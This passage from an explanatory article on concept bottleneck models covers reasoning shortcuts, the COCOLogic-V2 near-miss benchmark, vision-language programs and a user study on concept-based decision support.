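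Training the model on more tasks can also help. If a second task is to predict whether a picture shows both a dog and a car, the model can no longer negate both concepts, because it would then confuse pictures that show both with pictures that show neither. Combined with separate networks, this second task leaves only the correct solution.

Whether the model learns the right concepts depends on the data as well as the rule. In the digit-addition task, suppose the same network reads both digits. If the data include every pair of equal digits, the sums determine how it must read each digit, since two equal digits that add up to 14 must both be 7. But if each pair consists of an even and an odd digit, the network can swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on up to 8 and 9. It then reads every even digit as one too high and every odd digit as one too low, and the errors cancel, so every sum is still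 correct.

The danger of reasoning shortcuts is greatest for models that learn their concepts from classes and rules alone. Concept bottleneck models usually have concept labels for their training data, which rule out most shortcuts if the labels are correct and cover the relevant combinations. Kalampalikis and colleagues nevertheless describe leakage and reasoning shortcuts as connected, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern.

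### Do the models learn the rule?

When a dataset's rules are known, researchers can test whether a model has learned them. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) defines ten rules about the objects in everyday photographs, such as "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza" or "a couch or chair and no person". It has 25,000 training photographs and 3,500 test photographs.

The most useful test images are near misses, which violate a rule in only one respect. For the first rule, these are photographs with all three objects or only one of them. A model that has only learned that bottles and cups are common in the class will wrongly accept many of these, although it can easily reject a photograph of a giraffe. The table shows some of the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images that satisfy a rule and the accuracy on images that don't.

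| Concepts | Label predictor | Balanced accuracy (%) | Near misses (%) | Images that satisfy the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Linear | 94.0 | 44.1 | 96.0 |
| True labels | Small neural network | 99.6 | 94.3 | 99.6 |
| Object detector | Small neural network | 92.1 | 48.5 | 92.9 |
| CLIP | Small neural network | 86.5 | 27.1 | 92.2 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Its own rules | 82.3 | 48.5 | 76.6 |
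| None (ResNet-50) | – | 86.8 | 40.5 | 86.5 |

The linear predictor fails on near misses even with perfect concepts, because it can't express some of the rules. One such rule accepts exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. To accept any two but reject all three, the predictor would need a negative weight for each object, since adding it to the other two has to lower the score. But then one object alone would score higher than two, so the predictor would wrongly accept it. Most bottlenecks use a linear label predictor because it is easy to read, but this choice can prevent a model from using the right rule.

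With a more flexible predictor, the remaining errors come from the concepts. Accuracy on near misses falls from 94.3% to 48.5% when an object detector's labels replace the true ones. The Deep Concept Reasoner does no better than the detector on near misses and worse on images that satisfy the rule, although its logical form suits the task. Steinmann and colleagues attribute this to the concepts being noisy and numerous. They also caution that a model could pass the test for the wrong reason, for instance by using water to recognise pictures with as many people as surfboards.

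### Programs that query a vision-language model

A vision-language program separates recognition from reasoning. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) give a vision-language model a few example images, some of which satisfy an unknown rule. The model proposes relevant objects, properties and actions, then lists which of them occur in each image. A search algorithm combines these into programs using "and", "or", "not" and counting, and keeps the program that classifies the most examples correctly. It breaks ties by choosing the most probable program, where words that are frequent in the positive examples count as more probable. One resulting program was "there is an object with the property *round*".

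Wüst and colleagues compared five vision-language models with and without such programs on five datasets. Average accuracy rose by 5.5 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy fell in 5 of the 25 comparisons. The gains were largest, at 16 to 40 points, for pictures of computer-drawn objects with complex rules. Using programs also took less computation than reasoning at length in text. On one dataset, GPT-5 reached 78.5% accuracy with about 116,000 tokens of reasoning, and 81.8% with a program and about 17,000 tokens.

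The programs make some shortcuts easy to remove. One program used the colours red and gold, which happened to distinguish the examples but weren't part of the rule. After the researchers deleted both words from the vocabulary, accuracy rose by 13.3 points. But a person still has to recognise the shortcut, and a program can fit the examples with the wrong rule. With 20 examples for "carrying a surfboard", the program only checked whether someone was holding something, but with 100 it also required a surfboard.

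The program itself makes the decision from the lists of objects, and it is the same for every image, unlike the Deep Concept Reasoner's rules. But a vision-language model produces the lists, and how it recognises what is in an image remains unexplained. Wüst and colleagues found that these models sometimes left out properties they could recognise, such as size. The programs also can't express spatial relations, such as a hull being on the sea.

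Steinmann and colleagues tested the method on a small version of their dataset, with 24 training images per rule. With Gemma 4 as the vision-language model, programs reached a balanced accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 65.4% when Gemma classified the images directly. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 75.5% without a program. Programs that received the true object labels reached 89.2% (the paper's text gives 88.5%), so most errors seem to come from recognising the objects rather than from finding the rule.

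### Do concepts help people decide?

Even an imperfect bottleneck could be useful if people can notice and correct its mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants. One group decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and the other distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest".

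Each participant classified ten items. Some had no help, some saw only the model's prediction, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the prediction change. The model was right on eight of the ten items. The results for the emails were:

| Support | Participants' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76 |
| Prediction only | 81 |
| Prediction and concepts | 83 |
| Prediction and concepts that users can change | 83 |

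All three kinds of support helped, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, however, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts improve decisions more than a prediction alone only if people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively change them. The last condition calls for some caution because participants chose whether to change concepts, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited for the sparrow study, mostly because it is hard to keep online participants attentive. They add that wrongly detected concepts may reduce people's trust in the model, which is reasonable if the concepts are meant to be the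 reasons for its predictions.
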